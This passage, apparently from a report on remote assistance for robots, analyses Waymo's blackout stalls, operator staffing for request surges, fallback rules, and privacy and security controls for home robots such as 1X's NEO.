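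SFCTA also says that more than 1,500 robotaxis stalled at dark junctions or in traffic lanes. That is nearly twice Jacobs's figure for the whole Bay Area fleet, so SFCTA may have counted a vehicle each time it stalled.

Waymo told the supervisors that the surge had also delayed answers on its hotline for first responders. City officials complained of slow responses to their emergency staff, including one that took almost an hour. The same surge that stopped a vehicle could therefore delay a firefighter calling to report that it was blocking a road. A home-robot company would risk the same failure if its operators also answered residents' emergency calls. The emergency line needs its own staff, even if they have little to do most days.

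### Competing explanations

Waymo attributes the delays to too many requests coming at once, but rough arithmetic suggests that this can't account for the longest ones. If every one of the 7,000 crossings had led to a request that took 30 seconds to handle, Waymo's roughly 70 agents would have needed 50 minutes to handle them all. If 400 vehicles had asked at the same moment, the last would have waited two and a half minutes, or about ten minutes with only 20 agents available. The 30 seconds is an assumption, and Waymo's account doesn't give the number of requests. But a 40-minute delay suggests a further problem, such as a lost connection, advice that didn't get a vehicle moving, or traffic that blocked it.

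CBS News' *Waymo execs testify at San Francisco City Hall about their vehicles' actions* reports that the vehicles lost contact with Waymo when the mobile network failed. Most pulled over and parked, but 63 stopped in junctions to wait for instructions. This differs from Waymo's account of a request backlog, because a vehicle without a connection can't send a request. Both explanations could still be true, for different vehicles or at different times that evening.

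In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Bryant Walker Smith speculated about three possible causes. The vehicles might have lost all wireless communication, or stayed connected but rejected everything the agents suggested. Alternatively, Waymo might have sorted, queued and reassigned its requests poorly, which could cause much longer delays than a shortage of agents alone. Smith has seen this last weakness across the industry, and it fits the arithmetic well.

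Some robotaxis were also blocking others, and allocation rules that score each robot separately, including the Whittle index, can't account for this. Answering a car at the back of a blocked line achieves nothing until the car at the front has moved.

Experts also disagreed about the remedy. In Cyprus Mail's *Waymo's San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026), Missy Cummings of George Mason University argues that the federal government should regulate remote operations and make companies keep a backup for catastrophic failures. Philip Koopman of Carnegie Mellon University wants regulators to demand proof that companies can handle an earthquake. Billy Riggs, an engineering professor at the University of San Francisco, told CBS News that the vehicles could have pulled over without mobile service and blamed regulators for requiring a connection. Riggs has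 a point about precautionary questions, since a vehicle that skips them avoids the wait for an answer. But the 63 retrievals suggest that some vehicles did need people, and Cummings's backup would have helped those vehicles more.

### Since the blackout

Waymo's main response was a software update that gives its vehicles information about regional outages, so they can cross dark junctions more decisively. At the March hearing, it also described extra training for hotline staff and a triage system for operational problems. It agreed with city officials that it relied too heavily on first responders to move its vehicles, but it declined to say how long disabled vehicles had blocked traffic or when it would have the capacity to respond faster.

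The fleet got stuck again on 4 July 2026, during San Francisco's Independence Day celebrations. Trock (2026), in *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam*, reports that idling vehicles ran out of battery and blocked traffic for hours. The incident showed that the vehicles could still fail together for another reason, here because the same jam was draining all their batteries. It did not test the outage update, which concerns dark signals, and remote advice cannot move a car with a flat battery.

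Two weeks later, Lurie asked for statewide standards for self-driving vehicles during major events and emergencies, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026). *Federal lawmaker steps in after S.F. Waymo fiascos* (Pho, 2026) describes proposed federal standards meant to keep robotaxis from blocking first responders.

### Staffing for requests that come in batches

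Daw and colleagues calculated how many operators a service needs when requests arrive in batches. In their main example, a batch is a set of simulated versions of one vehicle's situation, but they note that bursts of requests and closely spaced groups of vehicles could also create batches.

The main result is that the number of operators needed rises in direct proportion to the size of the batches, but less than in proportion to how often they arrive. A simplified formula, which Daw and colleagues offer only as a guide to intuition, makes the difference visible:

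N ≈ n × b + z × √(n × (n + 1) × b / 2)

Here n is the number of requests in a batch, b is the average number of batches that arrive during one handling time, and z again determines the spare capacity. If n is 1, the formula becomes the square-root staffing rule.

Suppose the hypothetical fleet sends its usual 100 requests an hour in ten batches of ten. With a handling time of three minutes, b is 0.5, and the z that gave eight operators for independent requests now gives 12. Doubling the batch size raises the number to 24, while doubling how often batches arrive raises it only to 20, although the fleet sends 200 requests an hour either way. Frequent small batches partly even out over time, but the requests within one batch all arrive together, so Daw and colleagues warn that treating batches as a higher rate of single requests always leads to too few operators.

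When batches are rare, as blackouts are, the formula becomes unreliable and the choice of standard matters more. The paper considers two standards, one requiring immediate help for at least part of a batch and the other for the whole batch. If 40 robots ask at once twice a year, eight operators will usually meet the first standard, because at least one of them is likely to be free, but the last group of robots will still wait 12 minutes or more. Meeting the second would take at least 40 operators for 100 robots, all on duty throughout the year to cover two events.

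### A city of cars that all need help

In July 2024, 17 months before the blackout, Goodall described a much larger mismatch between operators and vehicles. He was studying how governments could stop self-driving vehicles across a city in an emergency, for instance by jamming wireless signals, marking roads as closed on digital maps or putting out traffic cones. Passengers might be unable to take over because future vehicles may have no steering wheel or pedals.

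If all cars drove themselves, about 147,000 would be on Boston's roads at an average moment. If they all needed help at once, and all 19,072 remote operators in Goodall's nationwide estimate spent five minutes on each car, the last cars would wait 35 minutes. But operators would work in shifts, and with a third of them on duty, the wait would be nearly two hours. A car whose software couldn't drive at all might need an operator for its entire trip.

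Goodall was writing about deliberate restrictions, so he didn't predict the events in San Francisco. But his warning applies to accidents too, including the possibility that whatever stops the vehicles also cuts them off from their operators.

### Reserve operators

Extra operators clear a surge faster, but eliminating the wait takes a great many. The table shows the hypothetical fleet's 40 simultaneous requests, assuming each takes three minutes and no new ones arrive.

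| Operators free at the start | Longest wait | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 12 minutes | 6 minutes |
| 10 | 9 minutes | 4.5 minutes |
| 20 | 3 minutes | 1.5 minutes |
| 40 | None | None |

On-call staff are cheaper but start late. If eight reserve operators log in after six minutes, the longest wait falls only from 12 minutes to nine. A company with several centres can move work between them, as Waymo does when one of its four has an outage. This works well when a power cut affects one city, but less well when a faulty update creates a surge in every city at once.

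Sorting requests by urgency costs less than hiring enough operators for the worst case. If four of the 40 robots are holding something dangerous, the eight regular operators can attend to all four immediately, as long as each request includes what the robot is holding and how long it can safely wait.

### One answer for many robots

During a surge, operators may answer the same question dozens of times. Suppose software recognises that the 40 requests have the same cause, so one operator spends three minutes working out the answer and the team then spends 15 seconds per robot checking that it fits. All 40 robots are back at work in just over four minutes instead of 15 minutes. Waymo's outage update applies the same idea in advance by giving every vehicle information it might otherwise have requested.

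A shared answer also spreads mistakes. In Austin, one vehicle passed a stopped school bus because an agent wrongly answered "No", and software that reused such answers could send several vehicles past. A service should therefore share only facts that hold for every robot in the group, such as a power outage in their district. Robots in different kitchens need separate answers about whether a pan is hot. It is also sensible to try a shared answer on two or three robots before sending it to the rest.

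### Pausing work early

Electricity companies sometimes disconnect some customers to keep the rest of the network running, which they call load shedding. Zoox similarly makes fewer robotaxis available when its remote staff are too busy. If the 60 unaffected robots in the hypothetical fleet put down what they are holding and start no new chores, almost no new requests arrive. The queue then clears in about 12 minutes instead of 23, though some vacuuming is done late.

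The service has to pause new chores early. Waymo suspended its service 14 minutes after the mayor's message about the fire engine, by which time the streets were already jammed. An automatic trigger would be faster. With eight operators, the service could pause new chores once 16 requests are open, because the next robot to ask can expect to wait more than three minutes. On ordinary days, chance alone would produce that many open requests less than 1% of the time, so unnecessary pauses would be rare.

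### Staggering software updates

A company can limit the damage from a faulty update by installing it on a few robots first. Five robots in the hypothetical fleet normally send a total of five requests an hour. If a bad update doubles this to ten, the company can't be sure after one hour, because five robots without the update would send ten or more requests in about one hour out of 30. After a ten-hour day, it has about 100 requests instead of 50, a difference too large to be chance. In the meantime, eight operators can easily handle five extra requests an hour.

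This delay conflicts with rapid learning. The system in *Learning while Deploying* sends frequent updates to all its robots, so a bad update could reach the whole fleet long before anyone had a day's results. A home service could train its policy continuously but release it once a week. Staggering releases also doesn't help when a power cut or a new milk carton affects many robots at once, because the old version may be just as unsure as the new one.

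### Rules for robots that get no answer

Local fallback rules are the most valuable preparation because they work even when every operator is busy or the network is down. Smith wants the industry's definitions to set a minimum for what counts as a safe stop. He argues that a vehicle that pauses in a live traffic lane where a human driver wouldn't may not deserve the label "level 4", which is for vehicles that don't rely on a person to take over.

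Engineers should design the fallback to last through a surge. Being able to hold a glass safely for three minutes seems enough on an ordinary day, when few requests wait longer than two minutes, but when 40 robots ask at once, 32 of them wait at least three minutes.

Precautionary questions, which a robot sends even when it could confidently proceed, need a different rule. A home robot could wait 20 seconds for an answer and then continue if its estimate was still good. A robot that was unsure would have to stay in its fallback state.

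### Rehearsing a surge

Drills can show whether these measures work together. Smith has called for emergency planning that involves local officials and covers lost communications, overwhelmed remote assistants and overwhelmed retrieval crews. A federal advisory committee, since disbanded, made a similar recommendation in late 2024.

For the hypothetical fleet, engineers could run an unannounced drill that replays 40 recorded requests to eight operators while colleagues call the emergency line and disconnect one operator centre. They would measure how long the robots with the shortest safe waiting times had to wait, and whether operators took longer than three minutes per request under pressure. The drill has to be full size, because eight robots would not create a queue for eight operators. It should also use a separate team, so that requests from real robots don't wait behind recorded ones.

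A recording doesn't change when an answer comes late, so it can't show vehicles blocking each other or batteries running down as a result. A company would have to test those effects in a simulator or with physical robots.

### From streets to kitchens

A surge of requests from home robots should be easier to contain in one respect, because robots in separate homes can't block each other. A stuck home robot also won't hold up an ambulance in the street, though it could block a paramedic in a narrow hallway.

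A power cut may be worse indoors because the household's router probably fails too, and a robot without its own mobile connection then can't reach an operator, however many are on duty. The robot may be in a dark room where a resident is feeling for a torch, so it should light itself up and stay off the stairs. It should also allow for gas hobs, which can keep burning without electricity.

Home robots are also harder to retrieve than Waymo's vehicles, which crews could walk up to in the street, because somebody has to let the technician in. At one hour per visit, five technicians would need a full working day to visit 40 homes. Many of the households would probably also phone the company, so it should message all of them to explain what has happened and how to move the robot safely.

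When the power returns, 40 robots may reconnect and try to resume their chores at once, which could start a second surge. The service can prevent this by letting eight resume every three minutes. Even if every robot needs three minutes of help, all 40 are working again within 15 minutes, and none has to wait for an operator while holding a glass.

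## Limiting what remote operators see and do in a home

Each time a robot asks for help, a stranger may see inside someone's home. In the hypothetical fleet, the lower of the two thresholds compared earlier would more than double how often this happens. A service therefore has to limit what operators can see and do, but some limits that protect privacy also delay or prevent help.

### What a session exposes

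An operator guiding a gripper needs live video, which also shows whatever is in front of the camera. Ken Goldberg, a robotics researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, gives receipts and bills as examples in CBS News' *Are humanoid robots ready to scrub your kitchen and take out the trash?* Kathleen McGee, a technology lawyer interviewed for TechRadar's *Neo robot sounds like the answer to our home chore prayers* (2025), adds the layout of the home and images of everyone in it, including children. 1X's NEO also has four microphones, so a session could expose a phone call in the next room.

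Anyone who can read the robot's schedule may also learn when the house is empty, because 1X suggests that owners give NEO a list of chores, pick a time and come back to a cleaner home. Visitors are a separate problem, because a babysitter or a child's friend never agreed to be seen by a remote operator.

A robot with arms also gives the operator physical control. *1X NEO Home Robot Order Today* (Jang, Sleeper and Børnich, 2025) advertises that NEO can open doors for guests from the first day and carry about 25 kilograms. Somebody who takes over NEO might be able to let a burglar in, which they couldn't do by hacking a security camera to find out when the house is empty.

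### Operators, recordings and intruders

An authorised operator may look at more than the job requires, or photograph the screen with a phone. In 2023 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) accused Ring, Amazon's home-camera company, of giving employees and contractors far too much access to customers' videos. One employee had watched thousands of recordings of women in private spaces such as bedrooms and bathrooms. Ring agreed to pay $5.8 million. Encryption wouldn't have prevented this, because the employee had legitimate access. A service can reduce the risk by letting operators open a robot's camera only when that robot has sent a request, and by logging every session for someone else to review.

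Stored recordings can reach people who never took part in the session. In 2020, development versions of iRobot's Roomba J7 vacuum photographed testers' homes to provide training data. According to SMARTmania, gig workers in Venezuela labelled the objects in the pictures, and some of the images ended up in closed social media groups, including one of a woman on a toilet. The leak became public in 2022. The testers had agreed to the data collection. iRobot and the labelling company both said that the sharing broke their contracts, but enforcing a contract can't undo the copying of an image. The images came from test units, so the case doesn't show that ordinary customers' images leaked.

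Tau Robotics began renting out humanoid cleaners in San Francisco in July 2026 for $30 an hour, and it records every visit. KTVU's *Robot house cleaning service is being offered in this Bay Area city* reports that each robot has cameras on its head and both wrists. One operator watches the live feed. Supervisors and support staff can see the footage after a complaint or a safety problem, and Tau's engineers and the contractors that store and process its data also have access. Customers can't refuse the recording, and Tau trains its models on unblurred faces. The company has disabled the robots' microphones. Its chief executive, Alexander Koch, told CBS News that Tau has "full control" over the data because it owns the cameras, networking and computers, a claim that is hard to reconcile with its use of outside contractors.

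People without permission can also gain control of a home robot. In May 2024, strangers took over Ecovacs Deebot X2 robot vacuums in several US cities, the Australian broadcaster ABC reported later that year. One owner in Minnesota found that somebody was using his vacuum's camera and remote control, and then heard racist abuse from its speaker. Ecovacs blamed passwords stolen from other services, but security researchers had already found a way around the PIN meant to protect the camera.

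A stolen password could do more damage with 1X's NEO robot because its owners can control it from anywhere with a phone and a virtual-reality headset. The Jerusalem Post reports that 1X's chief executive, Bernt Børnich, has acknowledged that a security breach is always possible. A single flaw may also expose many homes at once. A Fortune (2025) headline describes a man who accidentally gained access to thousands of robot vacuums.

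### What 1X promises for NEO

1X's *Privacy Policy* (2025) covers the company's website, orders and job applications, but doesn't mention the robot's video or audio, or remote operators. Neither does 1X's *Pre-Order Terms* (2025). Buyers also have to accept separate Terms of Sale, which 1X presents at the time of purchase. They can get their deposit back until 14 days after 1X invites them to order, so they should ask for the Terms of Sale before then.

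The best available account of the controls comes from 1X's public statements and press coverage. The owner has to approve each session with an Expert, 1X's term for a remote operator. SMARTmania reports that the lights around the NEO robot's ears change colour while an Expert is connected, but 1X's product page describes them only as showing the robot's status, such as its battery level or attention.

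Accounts of 1X's other promises differ. Owners can mark no-go zones such as bedrooms and bathrooms. According to one account, 1X keeps NEO out of these rooms only when a person is controlling it remotely. According to SMARTmania, NEO never enters them, so it can't clean a protected bathroom even when working autonomously. It is also unclear whether the blurring covers only the faces of people who don't want to appear or, as The Jerusalem Post suggests, their whole bodies.

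1X uses data from household tasks to improve NEO, but owners can opt out at any time, and the company says it doesn't sell the data or build profiles from it. Even when NEO works alone, it sometimes sends sensor data to 1X's servers, which aren't supposed to keep it. eWeek's *1X NEO Humanoid Robot Offers Home Chore Help* adds that 1X encrypts customer data, restricts access to it and lets owners review what they share in the app. Opting out late has a limited effect, though, because McGee warns that once a company has trained a model on someone's data, it is "virtually impossible to completely unwind".

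SMARTmania and TechRadar describe no independent test of any of these controls. The early press trial in which a person slowly steered NEO showed how well teleoperation worked, but it didn't show whether the blurring worked. A reviewer with a robot could check several promises in an afternoon by walking past the camera in dim light, asking an Expert to drive into a no-go zone, and refusing a session. Checking how 1X stores data and who can open it is harder because an auditor would need access to the company's servers.

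### When nobody approves the session

Asking the owner to approve a remote session works well for booked chores, because the owner expects it. When a robot gets stuck unexpectedly, the owner may be out or in the shower and unable to approve the session.

Suppose nobody answers 30% of the approval prompts in the hypothetical fleet. Five of its 100 requests an hour come from robots that can safely wait only 30 seconds, so on average 1.5 of these an hour would get no help, however many operators were on duty. That is three times as many as would miss the 30-second limit because all eight operators were busy.

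Even a resident who answers promptly might need 20 seconds to find the phone and read the message, which is twice the average wait in the queue. The service should request approval as soon as the robot asks for help, so that the two waits overlap, and an operator shouldn't sit idle until the resident answers. Owners could also give some permissions in advance, such as always allowing a question about a picture of a bowl, allowing live video of the kitchen during working hours, and requiring approval each time for anything else. 1X's time windows already offer a simple version of this.

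### Blurred hands and forbidden rooms

If the software blurs whole figures, an operator closing a dishwasher may not see a child's fingers on the edge of the door. Blurring only faces keeps hands visible but makes people easier to recognise by their clothes or tattoos. A better approach is to replace each person with a plain silhouette that shows where the arms and hands are. The robot's software should also stop its arm whenever a hand comes too close, whether or not the operator can see it.

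Blurring is also hard to do reliably. Suppose the software misses a person in 1% of video frames. In a three-minute session at 30 frames per second, the operator would see that person clearly in 54 frames and could take a screenshot of any of them. The software could keep blurring the same area for a second or two after it loses track of someone, but this might hide a pan that the person has just put down.

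SMARTmania also notes that a blurred face does nothing to hide the letters on the table or the dishes in the sink.

Even when a no-go zone keeps the robot out of a bedroom, its camera may still capture the room from the hallway through an open door, so the software also has to black out that part of the picture. The safety problem depends on which version of the rule 1X uses. If NEO can clean the bathroom alone but no operator can control it there, it could get stuck with the tap running. If it never enters the room, it can't get stuck there unless it loses track of its position. In either case, the operator needs a way, without seeing the room, to tell the robot to turn off the tap or back out along its own route.

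A light that shows when someone is controlling the robot remotely causes no delay and hides nothing from the operator. It only helps people who can see it and know what its colour means, and a hacker who controls the robot's software may be able to turn it off. Engineers could prevent that by wiring the light to the video connection so that the robot can't send any pictures while the light is off.

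### Tests of filtered video

*The Privacy-Utility Tradeoff for Remotely Teleoperated Robots* (Butler et al., 2015) reports two surveys and an experiment. The surveys asked people about their privacy concerns and their opinions of different video filters. In the experiment, people teleoperated a robot while seeing the scene through different filters, so the researchers could measure how much each filter interfered with the task.

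The people surveyed wanted protection from remote operators and preferred some filters to others. Butler and colleagues found a filter that protected privacy and still let operators do the task in the experiment. But a filter that leaves enough detail to pick up an object may hide a crack in a glass or steam above a pan. A service would have to repeat the test for each kind of chore, with people moving through the scene, and measure accidents as well as completed tasks.

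Residents' opinions about NEO are less well documented. TechRadar asked its WhatsApp followers how they felt about a remotely controllable robot learning from data collected in their homes, and 870 answered. About 47% were unsure about the data but thought a housekeeping robot would be "awesome", 39% called it a total breach of privacy, 8% had always dreamed of such a robot, and fewer than 6% were happy for it to train in their home. The respondents chose to take part, and the most popular answer combined doubt about the data with enthusiasm for the robot, so the poll can't show how many people would buy a robot or accept an operator. But it suggests that enthusiasm for the robot shouldn't count as consent to the data collection.

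### Letting only a small team see each home

A household may feel more comfortable if the same few people always help its robot. The company can arrange this by splitting its operators into small teams, each responsible for some of the homes. But small teams have longer queues, because one team may have several robots waiting while another has nothing to do.

The table uses the Erlang C formula with the hypothetical fleet's usual load of 100 three-minute requests an hour. The last column shows the number of employees who might see a given home if the service runs around the clock and each person is active for 35 hours a week.

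| Teams | Operators on duty | Mean wait | Wait over 2 minutes | Employees per home |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One team of 8 | 8 | 10 seconds | 2% | 39 |
| Two teams of 4 | 8 | 38 seconds | 12% | 20 |
| Four teams of 2 | 8 | 115 seconds | 29% | 10 |
| Two teams of 5 | 10 | 9 seconds | 2% | 24 |
| Four teams of 3 | 12 | 16 seconds | 5% | 15 |

Splitting eight operators into four teams makes the mean wait more than 11 times as long. The company can avoid most of the added wait by staffing four teams of three, which takes 50% more operators on duty. Even then, 15 employees could see each home over a week, which is probably more than customers imagine when a company promises them a small team.

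Operators who know a home could make up some of the lost time. If knowing the kitchen saves them 20 seconds per request, two teams of four have a mean wait of about 21 seconds instead of 38. But these operators also learn the household's routines, so a dishonest one could do more harm than one who sees the home only once.

A reasonable compromise is to send each request to the home's usual team first, and to another team if everyone on that team is busy. Waiting times would be close to those of a single team of eight, and well over half of requests would still go to someone familiar. Households that object to strangers could choose to wait for their own team, except when the robot is holding something dangerous.

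### Showing operators only what they need

The type of request should determine what an operator sees. A question about a bowl may need only one picture, while guiding a glass into a rack needs live video.

| Request | What the operator needs | What the service can leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Is this bowl dirty? | A cropped picture of the bowl | Live video, sound, address |
| Which slot should the glass go in? | A picture of the rack and its dimensions | The rest of the kitchen |
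| Guide the glass into the rack | Live video around the gripper | Faces, sound, other rooms |
| Move the robot off the stair | A wide live view with people's positions | Faces, sound, stored video |

If 60 of the fleet's 100 hourly requests needed only a still picture, operators would watch 120 minutes of live video each hour instead of 300. The still pictures would also be easier than video to check for private details before anyone saw them.

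A picture can be too narrow, though. A close-up of a pan might leave out the lit hob beside it, and the operator might confidently give the wrong answer. Operators should therefore be able to ask for a wider view, and the software should record who asked and why. If operators need the wider view for most requests of one type, the company should make it the default for that type.

An operator may need live video to free a gripper, but nobody needs to keep it afterwards unless something went wrong or the owner agreed to its use for training. Deleting it reduces the consequences of a later breach, subpoena or search warrant, all of which McGee lists as ways supposedly private data can be exposed. After an accident, the company might keep a short recording for longer and give only the investigators access.

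### Emergency access without approval

If a robot is holding hot oil and nobody answers the approval prompt, the operator should probably be able to help anyway. But an emergency exception can easily become routine. In the example above, 1.5 urgent requests an hour went unanswered. Applying the exception to them would mean 15 sessions without approval over a ten-hour day, or about one a week for each home.

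Better fallback states would prevent many of these sessions, because a robot that has already put the pan down can wait for the owner. An operator could also send a fixed command without seeing anything. Koch says Tau's technicians can put a robot into a safety mode that makes it lie down on the floor. That would suit a robot in an empty hallway, but not one holding hot oil or standing next to a toddler. Goldberg warns that these machines are heavy and could hit people while trying to get up after a fall.

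The robot should give an operator live video only after detecting a specific hazard, such as smoke, a person on the floor or its own position on a stair. The software could then show the operator that room for three minutes, announce the session aloud and notify every adult in the household. Another employee should review the recording within a day and tell the owner why the operator connected. This exception should require the owner's consent when setting up the robot. If the owner refuses, the robot should not handle hot oil.

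### Operators in other countries

Hiring operators abroad, as Waymo does, can lower wages and make night shifts easier to fill, at the cost of some extra network delay.

Operators' working conditions probably matter more for privacy than the country they work in. The Roomba leak involved gig workers who had access to stored images. Operators who see only live video and work in a supervised room without personal phones have far fewer opportunities to copy a picture. But it is harder for a customer to get redress when the operator is abroad. A family in Ohio whose images leak from another country may have to rely entirely on the company, because police and courts in that country may not act on the family's behalf.

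The same issue will arise in Europe if 1X starts selling NEO there in 2027 and keeps all its Experts in the United States.

### Privacy and security law

In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires companies to have a legal basis for using personal data, to collect no more than they need for a stated purpose and to protect it. A service that streams video of a whole kitchen to check whether one bowl is dirty would have trouble justifying how much it collects. The GDPR also restricts transfers of personal data outside the European Economic Area, and letting a contractor abroad watch a live feed can count as a transfer.

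Product-security rules cover the robot itself. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act requires makers of connected products to design them securely and fix vulnerabilities throughout a support period. Under its timetable, companies have had to report actively exploited vulnerabilities since September 2026, and most other duties apply from December 2027. These rules address intruders such as those who took over the Ecovacs vacuums, while an operator's misuse of legitimate access falls mainly under privacy law.

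The United States has no general federal privacy law, but TechRadar counted 20 states with data privacy laws in April 2025. Some narrower state laws can also have a large effect. Sony couldn't sell its AIBO robot dog in Illinois because the dog's face recognition conflicted with the state's biometric privacy law. California requires connected devices to have reasonable security features. It also generally requires everyone's consent to record a confidential conversation, an issue Tau avoids by disabling its microphones.

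The FTC can also act against companies that mislead customers. If 1X promised to blur people and its operators could still see them clearly, the agency could treat the promise as deceptive, even in a state without its own privacy law. Specific public promises are therefore useful to customers, but only if somebody checks whether the company keeps them.

Visitors remain the hardest case. The GDPR protects them as well as the owner, and an owner who approves a session can't consent for a visiting adult. A guest is also unlikely to know what a coloured ring on a robot's ear means. A spoken announcement at the start of each session would at least give the guest a chance to object or leave the room.
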